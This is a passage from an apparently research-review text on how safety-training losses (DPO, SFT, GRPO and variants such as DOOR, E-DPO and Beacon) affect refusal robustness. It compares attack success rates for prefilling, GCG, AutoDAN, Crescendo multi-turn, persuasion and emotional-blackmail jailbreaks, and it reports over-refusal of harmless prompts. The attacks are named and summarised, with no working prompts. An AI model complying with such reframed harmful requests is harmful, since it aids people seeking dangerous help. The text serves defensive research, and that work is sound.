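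*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. The effect grows when an incorrect response has an embedding similar to a correct one, as in Razin's theory, and when the model gave the incorrect response a low probability. *ANCORA* (2026) adds that GRPO concentrates its penalties on the few wrong answers it samples, so a model can learn to avoid those answers instead of wrong answers in general.

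These GRPO results come from tasks with checkable answers, not from refusals. But because GRPO scores each response relative to its group, a similar problem could arise in safety training. Suppose four refusals score 0.90 and four score 0.92. GRPO would adjust these scores to −1 and +1, the same values it would give if four responses had complied and scored 0 while four had refused and scored 1. A trivial difference in style would then push the model as hard as the difference between refusing and complying. A reward that records only whether the model refused would avoid this, because eight refusals would all score the same and cause no update.

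## Refusal losses compared across four kinds of attack

Razin and colleagues traced the refusals lost under DPO to training pairs whose two responses were similar. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO teaches refusal poorly even when every pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. They compared DPO with SFT and two losses of their own on four kinds of attack, so their results can show whether the choice of loss matters more for some attacks than for others.

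The researchers started from the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B and trained them on 400 harmful requests. For each request, the preferred answer was a refusal written by the original model, and the rejected answer came from a copy they had trained to be harmful. They checked every pair by hand. Training with every method also included 400 ordinary instructions, which counted four times as much in the total loss.

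### How DPO's push towards refusal fades

Write Δ for the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, h(y_w) − h(y_l). Each training step moves the model in the direction

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The factor σ(−βΔ) is the weight on raising the refusal's probability and lowering the harmful answer's. It is one-half for every pair at the start of training and shrinks as the gap Δ widens, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.5, while Xu and colleagues used 0.1.

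| Gap Δ | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.27 |

A gap of 10 is small for a whole response because the log-ratios add up over its tokens. In a 100-token answer, an average change of 0.1 per token is enough to produce that gap.

The weight depends only on the gap, so training can reach a gap of 10 by making the harmful answer about 22,000 times less probable without making the refusal any more probable. The refusal may even become less probable, as in likelihood displacement. With a β of 0.5, the push towards refusal has almost stopped by that point.

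*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that GRPO's safety updates also become rare once a model is nearly always safe. If each of eight responses is safe 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain an unsafe one to learn from. This slowdown is less of a concern than DPO's, which can happen before the model has learned to refuse.

The table also suggests a simple remedy, lowering β. Zhao and colleagues report no DPO runs with a smaller β, so some of DPO's weakness in their experiment may come from the β they used. They also gave every method the same learning rate, ten times the one Xu and colleagues used for DPO.

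### The DOOR loss

Zhao and colleagues call their alternative dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR). It separates the two jobs that DPO combines:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x')\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the refusal. Its weight on raising the refusal's log-probability is always 1, however improbable the harmful answer has become. But *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, in a simplified case with two responses, SFT's push on the preferred response's score is proportional to the probability left on the other response. So SFT eases off when refusal is nearly certain, rather than whenever refusal is much more likely than the harmful answer.

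The second term, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the model "unlearn" the harmful answer by lowering its probability relative to the reference model. NPO's effect weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely, which helps keep training stable. Minimizing the harmful answer's probability without this weakening badly damaged the models' general abilities.

The prompt x′ in the first term is the request followed by the opening words of the harmful answer, so this term trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. Adding those words is a form of data augmentation, which creates new training examples by altering existing ones.

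A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". Zhao and colleagues identify these tokens by checking which ones a safer model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. In practice they use a DPO-trained model as the safer model, so their best method still depends on DPO.

### Results by attack

In the prefilling test, the attacker supplied the first 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful response. GCG appends an optimized suffix, and AutoDAN starts from human-written prompts and searches for a readable jailbreak. The multi-turn test used Crescendo, an automated attack that begins with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request over up to ten turns.

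Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3 8B, then on Gemma 2 2B.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7%, 34.6% | 30.7%, 19.0% | 19.8%, 9.8% | 52.1%, 55.4% |
| SFT, augmented data | 7.1%, 1.0% | 14.3%, 15.6% | 13.6%, 2.0% | 51.1%, 50.5% |
| DPO | 21.0%, 6.0% | 13.3%, 14.8% | 13.8%, 4.8% | 52.1%, 44.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5%, 0.9% | 9.3%, 10.6% | 9.5%, 1.5% | 48.9%, 52.5% |
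| W-DOOR | 3.4%, 0.5% | 9.3%, 10.3% | 8.8%, 2.0% | 44.7%, 34.7% |

The choice between SFT and DPO made a clear difference only for prefilling attacks. Three times as many succeeded with DPO as with SFT on Llama, and six times as many on Gemma. On GCG attacks, the two methods were within about a point of each other on both models.

DOOR differs from augmented SFT only in the unlearning term, so comparing those two rows shows what unlearning adds. Unlearning lowered GCG's ASR by 5 points on both models but made little difference to prefilling. However, the GCG and AutoDAN tests on the trained models reused texts made to fool the original model. An attacker who optimized a new text against each trained model would probably succeed more often.

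Zhao and colleagues also report that DPO made the models refuse too many harmless prompts. On Llama, the refusal rate on XSTest was 45.6% after DPO and 39.6% after SFT. They describe the test as 350 safe queries, but several of their rates don't correspond to a whole number of refusals out of 350. All of the rates do correspond to a whole number out of 450, the size of the full test, which includes 200 unsafe prompts. The rates therefore probably include correct refusals, and if so, they don't show that DPO caused more over-refusal.

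### The multi-turn test and framing

Of the four attacks, the multi-turn one is the most like a framing attack, because it uses plausible messages to make a harmful request seem natural in context. Prefilling and GCG don't do this. AutoDAN produces readable text, but it searches for whatever wording defeats the model rather than giving a believable reason for asking.

Most of the training barely helped on this test. The Llama rates are consistent with 94 dialogues, in which the attack succeeded 49 times against the original model, 48 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 42 after W-DOOR. Even the drop to 42 could be chance. The Gemma rates are consistent with 101 dialogues, with 51 successes after SFT and 45 after DPO, a gap too small to establish a difference. W-DOOR's drop from 56 successes to 35 is more convincing.

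These results don't fit the paper's claim that prefilling ASR is a reliable guide to overall robustness. The DPO model was the weakest of the four trained Gemma models against prefilling but the second strongest against multi-turn attacks. A public Llama model trained by representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal states instead of fitting preferences, failed against 33.8% of prefilling attacks but only 21.3% of multi-turn ones.

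The multi-turn test has two other weaknesses. The researchers replayed fixed dialogues in which the original model had written the earlier replies, so a trained model had to continue from helpful replies it might never have written itself. The judge also had to mark a response as a success if it helped the attacker's objective indirectly "in any way". This broad criterion may count some harmless answers as successes, which would keep the ASR high whatever the training.

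Crescendo escalates gradually and builds on the model's earlier replies, whereas a grieving user may make the whole request in one message. Crescendo may also split a task into pieces that each look harmless, while a framing attack asks for the same thing as the plain request. Zhao and colleagues report no ASR for the same requests put plainly, so nobody can calculate a framing effect from their results. Results from one attack also may not apply to another. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a test of several multi-turn attacks, found that role play, changes of topic and false arguments exploit largely separate weaknesses.

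In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models, again using 400 training pairs of the same kind. They used seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to each trained model's replies, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the mean ASR over the seven attacks. Most of these means were calculated from the separate results for each attack.

| Training | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
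|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3% | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 60.3% | 53.7% |
| DPO | 59.0% | 58.9% | 55.0% |
| DOOR | 59.7% | 61.3% | 54.1% |
| W-DOOR | 53.1% | 59.3% | 49.9% |
| TRACE | 26.6% | 27.1% | 27.3% |

SFT and DPO were never more than 1.4 points apart. W-DOOR helped on two of the models but not on Llama.

A different loss can help against multi-turn attacks even without multi-turn training data, as Li and colleagues show with their method, TRACE. TRACE weights each token of a refusal by how strongly the rest of the response depends on the model's tendency to refuse, measured using a copy of the model that has lost that tendency. Adding only this weighting to DPO cut the mean ASR on Llama from 58.9% to 41.3%.

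Part of the gain came from greater caution. The TRACE version of Llama refused 17.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 5.5% for the original. A milder setting refused 12.2%, about the same as W-DOOR, and still had a multi-turn ASR of 31.3%. The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper gives identical results for different models in several places, mostly for methods not shown here.

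### Why the loss matters more for prefilling

Once a response has begun, a language model tends to continue it consistently. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that this makes refusal training shallow. After "I cannot help", even a model without safety training can easily predict the rest of the refusal, so training changes mostly how it predicts the first few tokens. A prefilling attack replaces those tokens, and the model then tends to continue the attacker's opening instead of refusing. Their analysis applies to both SFT and DPO.

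Augmentation counters this with training examples in which a refusal begins after a harmful opening. Zhao and colleagues found that it greatly reduced prefilling ASR for the same loss, and that models trained without it usually became more vulnerable as the prefilled text grew longer. DPO gained less from augmentation than SFT did. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave a refusal a lower probability than the original model had. This is expected from the fading gradient, because DPO can reduce its loss by suppressing the harmful answer without learning what to write instead.

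The augmented examples closely resemble the prefilling attack, so this test mostly measures how well each loss teaches what the training data contain. SFT and DPO performed about equally badly against Crescendo, which no dialogue in the data resembled. Emotional framing may follow the same pattern. The choice between DPO and SFT could affect how firmly the model learns to refuse grieving users if the training data include such refusals, but may matter little if they don't.

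The size of the gap between SFT and DPO is also uncertain because the paper's table labels its SFT model as augmented but doesn't specify which version of DPO it shows. If that DPO model was trained without augmentation, the 14-point gap on Llama partly reflects the difference in training data.

### Changing what DPO stays close to

DOOR changes how the loss rewards refusals. A developer can also change the reference model's part in it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, point out that staying close to the reference model is undesirable for harmful requests, which it may be willing to answer. Their version, E-DPO, leaves the training prompt unchanged but calculates the reference probabilities as if a safety instruction came before each harmful request. The new optimum is

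$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x_s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where x_s is the request with the instruction added. With an invented reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, an instruction that raised the reference model's refusals from 50% to 80% would raise the trained model's from 88% to 97%.

The change also makes the gradient fade later. The model refuses less than its new reference, so training now starts from a negative gap and the weight begins above one-half.

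Su and colleagues trained one public SFT model with both losses and tested it on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used the plain requests and ten jailbreaks, including a version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack.

| Training | Plain requests | Persuasion | Average of all 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.3% | 26.8% | 44.5% |
| DPO | 27.5% | 28.8% | 42.0% |
| E-DPO | 23.5% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

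E-DPO lowered the average by 5 points and improved on DPO in every test. The improvement was smallest on persuasion, at under 2 points, and largest on an attack that optimizes suffixes, at 10.5 points. The framing effect of persuasion was 1.3 points after DPO and 3.5 after E-DPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was larger after E-DPO because E-DPO reduced compliance with plain requests more than with persuasive ones.

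The result also depends on the wording of the safety instruction. Su and colleagues tried four, and the figures above come from the best. With the worst, the average was 41.9%, almost the same as DPO's, and persuasion succeeded more often than it did after DPO (31.5%). Adding a standard system prompt at test time cut DPO's average to 35.8%, a larger improvement than E-DPO's. With that system prompt, E-DPO did reduce persuasion's success rate, from 30.0% to 23.0%. General helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10, but the researchers didn't test for over-refusal.

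### Six DPO-style losses on unfamiliar requests

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) report much larger differences in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They trained four base models on about 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on four other collections of harmful requests. Two automatic judges scored the responses, and the table shows the average ASR.

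| Training | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 23.0% |
| SFT | 52.7% | 59.3% | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| cDPO | 41.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 8.6% | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| IPO | 42.6% | 8.5% | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| rDPO | 39.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 23.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| ShaPO, reward version | 6.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

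Three of the variants were designed for data with wrong labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both assume that a share ε of the labels is wrong. cDPO gives each pair a weight of σ(−βΔ) − ε, so training widens the gap to a moderate size and narrows it if it grows larger. Training with rDPO keeps widening the gap, because the weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that look mislabelled.

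The results for cDPO, DPO and rDPO follow the order that the fading-gradient argument predicts. On all four base models, ASR was lower the longer the push lasted. Yang and colleagues didn't set out to test that explanation, and a longer push also means more training. All the methods shared one learning rate and one β, so plain DPO might have caught up with a higher rate or more steps.

ShaPO, the paper's own method, trains the model to keep its loss low under small changes to the roughly 1% of its neurons most closely tied to safety. The reward version also uses an outside reward model. On Llama 3 8B, ASR fell from 22.9% with DPO to 0.7% with ShaPO, but that version of ShaPO was built on Dr.DPO, which reached 2.1% on its own. ShaPO's protection against small changes lowered ASR by only 2.6 points when added to ordinary DPO without the reward model.

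SFT made three of the four models less safe, although it had worked well for Zhao and colleagues. The training data probably explains the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on refusals that people had checked, while the preferred response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair can still be harmful.

Yang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so some models with an ASR near zero may refuse far too many harmless requests. The two judges' results also differed widely. On one collection, the untrained Llama 3 8B had an ASR of 54.6% according to one judge and 12.4% according to the other.

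None of the tests used persuasion or emotional stories. The closest was SaladBench, which Yang and colleagues describe as hiding harmful aims in indirect or multi-step questions. Under the stricter judge, Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 31.6% after DPO, 5.4% after rDPO and 3.5% after Dr.DPO. The choice of loss can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed with requests outside the training data, but without plain versions of the same questions, the results don't show how much the indirect wording contributed.

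## Supervised, DPO and GRPO training tested on reworded harmful requests

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested the same requests in plain and reworded form, which Yang and colleagues did not do. It has 440 plain harmful requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, and 20 reworded versions of each request.

Five of the rewordings are persuasion techniques: logical appeal, evidence-based persuasion, expert endorsement, authority endorsement and misrepresentation. None is an emotional appeal. The other 15 consist of six writing styles (including slang, technical terms and role play), four encodings and five translations.

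In tests of eight models, persuasion almost always raised compliance. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests and with 82 to 95% of the persuasive ones, depending on the technique. Llama 3 8B complied with 22% of the plain requests and 45 to 60% of the persuasive ones.

### SFT and DPO on persuasive requests

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, used SORRY-Bench to compare training methods on four base models. They trained each model in six ways:

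- SFT on 20,000 general instructions.
- Safety SFT, which replaced 4,000 of the general examples with safety examples.
- Two further versions of SFT and safety SFT, in which GPT-4o had added written reasoning before each answer.
- Safety SFT followed by DPO on preferences from BeaverTails.
- Safety SFT with reasoning, followed by a weighted form of DPO on the model's own responses to jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection.

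Each cell gives the ASR on plain requests, then the average over the five persuasion techniques. Hu and colleagues don't report the techniques separately.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2%, 18.7% | 71.6%, 13.5% | 69.5%, 13.9% | 78.2%, 16.2% |
| SFT | 69.8%, 13.5% | 63.9%, 9.9% | 65.7%, 10.1% | 71.1%, 15.1% |
| SFT with reasoning | 63.4%, 13.4% | 45.2%, 9.3% | 30.0%, 9.5% | 52.5%, 11.7% |
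| Safety SFT | 43.9%, 9.7% | 21.1%, 4.6% | 16.8%, 3.0% | 52.0%, 10.3% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 14.1%, 7.6% | 13.4%, 5.6% | 10.2%, 4.0% | 9.5%, 5.4% |
| Safety SFT, then DPO | 6.6%, 1.5% | 2.7%, 0.1% | 2.5%, 0.1% | 3.2%, 0.5% |
| Weighted DPO | 8.4%, 2.8% | 1.1%, 0.1% | 1.8%, 0.5% | 1.8%, 0.5% |

Adding DPO to safety SFT cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 1.5% or less on every model. However, the DPO stage added new safety data, the BeaverTails preference pairs, as well as a new loss. SFT on the preferred responses from those pairs would have shown how much of the drop came from the data.

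Weighted DPO did no better than ordinary DPO on persuasion, and it did worse on Llama 2. These two methods also used different data and starting models.

Some of the gains may come from over-refusal, which Hu and colleagues did not test for. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and a model could do well on those while refusing any request that sounds suspicious. They also report that DPO reduced Mistral's MMLU score from 48.3% to 41.5%, but the paper gives the same score and spread for Llama 2 after DPO, so this may be a copying error.

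### An unexpected drop under persuasion

In every row of the table, persuasive requests succeeded less often than plain ones. Xie and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 complied with 67% of plain requests and 72 to 89% of persuasive ones. Hu and colleagues tested version 0.3, which also complied with 67% of plain requests but with only 15% of persuasive ones.

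When the rates on plain requests match, a new version of the model is unlikely to explain such a reversal. A difference in judging is a likelier cause. Xie and colleagues used a small model fine-tuned on human verdicts, while Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o with their own scoring rules. Persuasive requests are also harder to judge, because a response can look like compliance without fulfilling any part of the original request.

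Newer evidence is consistent with Xie and colleagues' findings. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) ran SORRY-Bench with its original judge on Qwen3.5-27B and found persuasion the most effective of the four groups of rewordings. The table above can still be used to rank the training methods if the judging affected them all alike, but it doesn't reliably measure the effects of framing.

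### Would reasoning about the aim help?

Hu and colleagues argue that current safety training teaches models to spot superficial signs of harm. A persuasive rewording can remove those signs without changing the aim. The wording should matter less if the model first writes down what the user wants and why it is harmful. For example, the library chatbot might write that both readers want the ending of a detective novel, and then refuse both.

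To test whether refusals depend on reasoning, the researchers looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose activity best separated correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions. They switched off the top 10% in the first 11 layers. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 100% to 99.6%. Two other Llama models showed the same pattern.

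The harmful requests in that test came from AdvBench and BeaverTails, and none were reworded to be persuasive. A model could refuse plain requests without these heads and still need them to recognize harmful ones disguised by a misleading story. Repeating the test on persuasive requests would have addressed the argument more directly.

The two versions of safety SFT give cleaner evidence, since they differ only in the written reasoning. Reasoning lowered the plain ASR on all four models, by 6.6 to 42.5 points. The persuasion ASR fell by 2 points on Llama 2 and 5 on Mistral but rose by about a point on the other two. If reasoning worked by revealing a disguised aim, it should have helped most with persuasion. The persuasion rates were already low, though, so they had less room to fall.

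### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

A model can explain correctly why a request is harmful and then answer it anyway. It can also reason badly and still give a safe answer. Hu and colleagues found one mismatch or the other in about 15% of failures. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as one response, so they designed a loss that treats them separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{reason}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\text{reason}} + w_{\text{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}, \qquad w_{\text{reason}}=\frac{d_{\text{reason}}}{d_{\text{reason}}+d_{\text{answer}}}$$

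GPT-4o scores the harm in each part from 0 to 1, and d is the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores for that part. The two weights add up to one. If the reasoning scores differ by 0.1 and the answer scores by 0.7, the reasoning gets a weight of one-eighth and the answer seven-eighths, so training concentrates on the part where the responses differ more in harm.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared this loss with ordinary DPO on the same data. The ASRs correspond to 15 successes among 2,200 persuasive requests for ordinary DPO and 12 for the weighted version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average ASR over plain requests and all 20 rewordings fell from 1.8% to 0.8%, but about four-fifths of that improvement came from encoded requests.

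The learning rate and the source of the training responses affected persuasion ASR more than the weights did. Llama 3.2 3B's persuasion ASR varied between 5.3% and 0.1% depending on the learning rate. At an even higher learning rate, the model's MMLU score fell to 26%, barely better than guessing. Mistral's persuasion ASR was 0.5% after training on its own responses and 3.0% after training on Llama 2's.

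The weighted models also did well against the persuasion attack by Zeng and colleagues, whose 40 techniques include emotional appeals. The attack's success rate on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 25% to 1.25%, apparently from 20 of 80 requests to one. The paper doesn't break this down by technique or report results for ordinary DPO or SFT, so this doesn't show that the weighted loss protects against emotional framing better than they do.

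### Evidence for and against reasoning

An attacker can make a reasoning model skip its reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. When Hu and colleagues did this to their weighted Llama 3.2 3B model, it still refused nearly everything. Persuasion succeeded on about 11 of 2,200 requests, compared with 2 when the model could reason. This suggests that the model's resistance didn't depend much on reasoning through each request. Training on written reasoning may have changed its refusals in some other way.

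General reasoning ability is not enough to prevent compliance either. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model trained to reason at length, complied with 26.9% of the persuasive requests, more than any of the untrained base models, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking complied with 1.5%. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) reports that psychological manipulation still worked on models with reasoning switched on. The three newer chatbots that Meincke and colleagues persuaded also reasoned before answering.

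Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Beyond Safe Answers* that the content of the reasoning matters. They scored the reasoning and answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separately on harmful requests. The answer was unsafe in 67% of responses with unsafe reasoning but in only 6% of those with safe reasoning. This correlation doesn't prove that safe reasoning caused the safe answers, because easy requests could produce both.

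Their training experiment is more informative. They developed a DPO variant with separate loss terms for the reasoning and the answer. Removing the reasoning term raised the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 11.9% to 46.2%, and that of prefilling attacks from 1.7% to 57.0%. Supervising the reasoning therefore made the model much harder to attack, at least with this method and model. The full method also made the model more cautious, reducing its compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 95.6% to 74.4%.

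### When every sample in a GRPO group is unsafe

Persuasive requests pose a different problem for GRPO, because it learns only from reward differences within a group of responses. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group average and less likely if it is below. The response's advantage measures this gap in standard deviations.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a harmful request, and each safe response earns a reward of 1 and each unsafe one 0. If three are safe, the rewards have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the safe responses an advantage of about 0.58 and the unsafe one about −1.73. If all four responses are equally safe or equally unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, even though it has the most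 to learn when all four are unsafe.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* calls this advantage collapse. If each response is safe with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both kinds is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight responses, the chance is 99% when p is 50% and 8% when p is 1%. If a tearful story moved a model from the first case to the second, most training on that story would be wasted. In a preliminary run on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, about half of the groups contained only unsafe responses.

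When advantages collapse, other terms in the objective can drive training. Some versions of GRPO include an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varied responses. If the bonus and the KL penalty have equal weight, as they did in this study, the optimum makes each unsafe response's probability proportional to the square root of its original probability. Two unsafe responses that began at 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. The model would become more varied without becoming safer, an effect the researchers observed during training and called unsafe diversification.

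Their remedy, Beacon, adds SFT on a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt, so training still has a safe target when every sample is unsafe. It also focuses GRPO on the responses with the largest differences in advantage. For harmless prompts, it rewards usefulness too and keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO on WildJailbreak

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B responds harmfully to WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts and to HarmBench prompts, and how often it refuses XSTest's harmless prompts. STAR-1, SafeChain and ThinkSafe are SFT recipes that teach safe reasoning.

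| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 35.0% | 0.4% |
| SFT on direct refusals | 28.1% | 24.4% | 37.6% |
| SFT, SafeChain | 36.4% | 41.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 29.3% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| SFT, ThinkSafe | 7.4% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 34.9% | 31.9% | 2.0% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 27.7% | 2.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |

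DPO and GRPO were about 5 points apart on WildJailbreak, while the SFT recipes in the table were 29 points apart. Since those recipes all use SFT, their data probably mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Using similar prompts was not enough, because SafeChain barely helped even though its training prompts came from WildJailbreak.

The methods may not have been trained on the same data. The researchers trained on ThinkSafe's data, but the paper doesn't specify what each comparison method used or how they built DPO's preference pairs. If GRPO used ThinkSafe's prompts, imitating safe answers worked far better than sampling responses and rewarding the safe ones. SFT followed by GRPO has identical rates on both harmful test sets, so one of those figures may be a mistake.

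Advantage collapse could explain some of GRPO's weak result, but probably not most of it. Beacon without the reference answers had an average safety error of 4.7%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO and 1.9% for the full method. This average combines three rates of harmful responses with the over-refusal rate. Without reference answers, Beacon couldn't learn from groups whose responses were all equally unsafe, so most of its improvement over GRPO must have come from its other changes. The heavy entropy bonus may also have worsened ordinary GRPO's result.

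Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Beacon had the lowest average safety error at every size, 15.6 to 30.4 points below the original model's. GRPO also did worse than ThinkSafe on WildJailbreak with the 4-billion-parameter model (34.5% against 7.5%, where lower is better). On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO gave fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe (12.4% against 21.2%). However, it also refused 25.6% of harmless prompts, against ThinkSafe's 1.6%, so its lower rate of harmful responses may come mostly from a greater tendency to refuse.

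*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar problem with adversarial rewrites of harmful requests. GRPO raised a model's refusals from 0% to 48%, but the rewards varied too little to make refusal consistent. The researchers therefore collected the model's best refusals and trained it to imitate them. For requests the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal. A developer could apply the same two steps to emotional stories that get a model to comply every time.

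### How close the experiments come to emotional wording

No published experiment appears to have trained one model with several algorithms on the same data and then compared plain harmful requests with emotional versions of them. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) came closest on the wording in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, where they added emotional blackmail to AdvBench requests by having the user claim that they would die unless the model answered. They tested seven released models trained with SFT, DPO or RLHF, and found that changes to the prompt significantly altered the attack success rate for all three training methods.

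Most of those models differ in their data and base model. The best-matched pair is Zephyr 7B before and after DPO, but the DPO stage added new data. The statistical tests also compared either one model under two prompts or two models under one prompt. Testing whether DPO changes the effect of emotional blackmail would require comparing that effect before and after DPO.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) controlled the training more closely but used no emotional wording. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless tasks with each of six objectives, then tried five jailbreaks, including role play. After training on school mathematics, the average attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for SFT with a KL penalty. After training on three other subjects, the rates for all six objectives were within 1.6 percentage points of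 one another.

The researchers report that the differences between the objectives grew with longer training, and that SFT and DPO became the most vulnerable. But the training data differed slightly, because DPO and ORPO also learned from unsafe responses marked as rejected, which SFT never saw. ORPO did well here but poorly in the experiment by Janiak and colleagues.

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) drew the data for both SFT and DPO from WildJailbreak. The two methods performed similarly on fixed test prompts but differed against an attack that searched for readable jailbreaks for each model. On a 14-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered that attack's success rate by 26 points and DPO lowered it by 3. DPO beat SFT in one of the four comparisons using this attack. A fixed set of sad stories might therefore miss a difference that would appear once users adapted their stories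 to the model.

The over-refusal in that study appeared mainly on harmless prompts designed to resemble jailbreaks, and less on XSTest. The GRPO study tested over-refusal only with XSTest, so it may have missed a similar problem.

Supervised fine-tuning alone can remove nearly all compliance with persuasive requests. Barmina and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 7,019 examples that combined a warm refusal with a self-help step and a referral to support services. Average compliance across SORRY-Bench's rewordings fell from 25.4% to 0.0%. A system prompt with similar guidance lowered average compliance only to 19.0%, although it affected persuasive requests the most.

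The fine-tuned model's refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 13.2% to 3.6%, so it wasn't refusing everything. But its refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts also fell, from 59.0% to 17.0%. Barmina and colleagues suggest that it treated the unsafe prompts as unrelated to the five subjects in its training data, which include suicide and weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of SORRY-Bench's 44 kinds of harm also lie outside those subjects, and the model refused practically all of them.

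## Data, model family and size compared with the algorithm

Barmina and colleagues made a model refuse persuasive requests without using a preference algorithm, so the choice of training data may matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested both choices on one model, Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2.

### Better average scores, unchanged safety

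They scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories, including safety. The table shows their best recipe one step at a time.

| Training | Average score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | 91.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, the best of 14 data sets | 61.0 | 91.9 |
| PPO on the same data | 62.2 | 91.8 |
| PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 | 91.9 |

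Ivison and colleagues found that good preference data added 4.2 points to the average score, PPO another 1.2 and the larger reward model 0.6, and they rank the three in that order of importance. But no step changed the safety score by more than 0.1 points, so the ranking reflects gains in other abilities, such as truthfulness and following instructions.

Two of the 14 data sets, both from Chatbot Arena, lowered the safety score after DPO, to 67.3 and 58.1. With the other 12, the score was between 89.5 and 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer more toxic responses.

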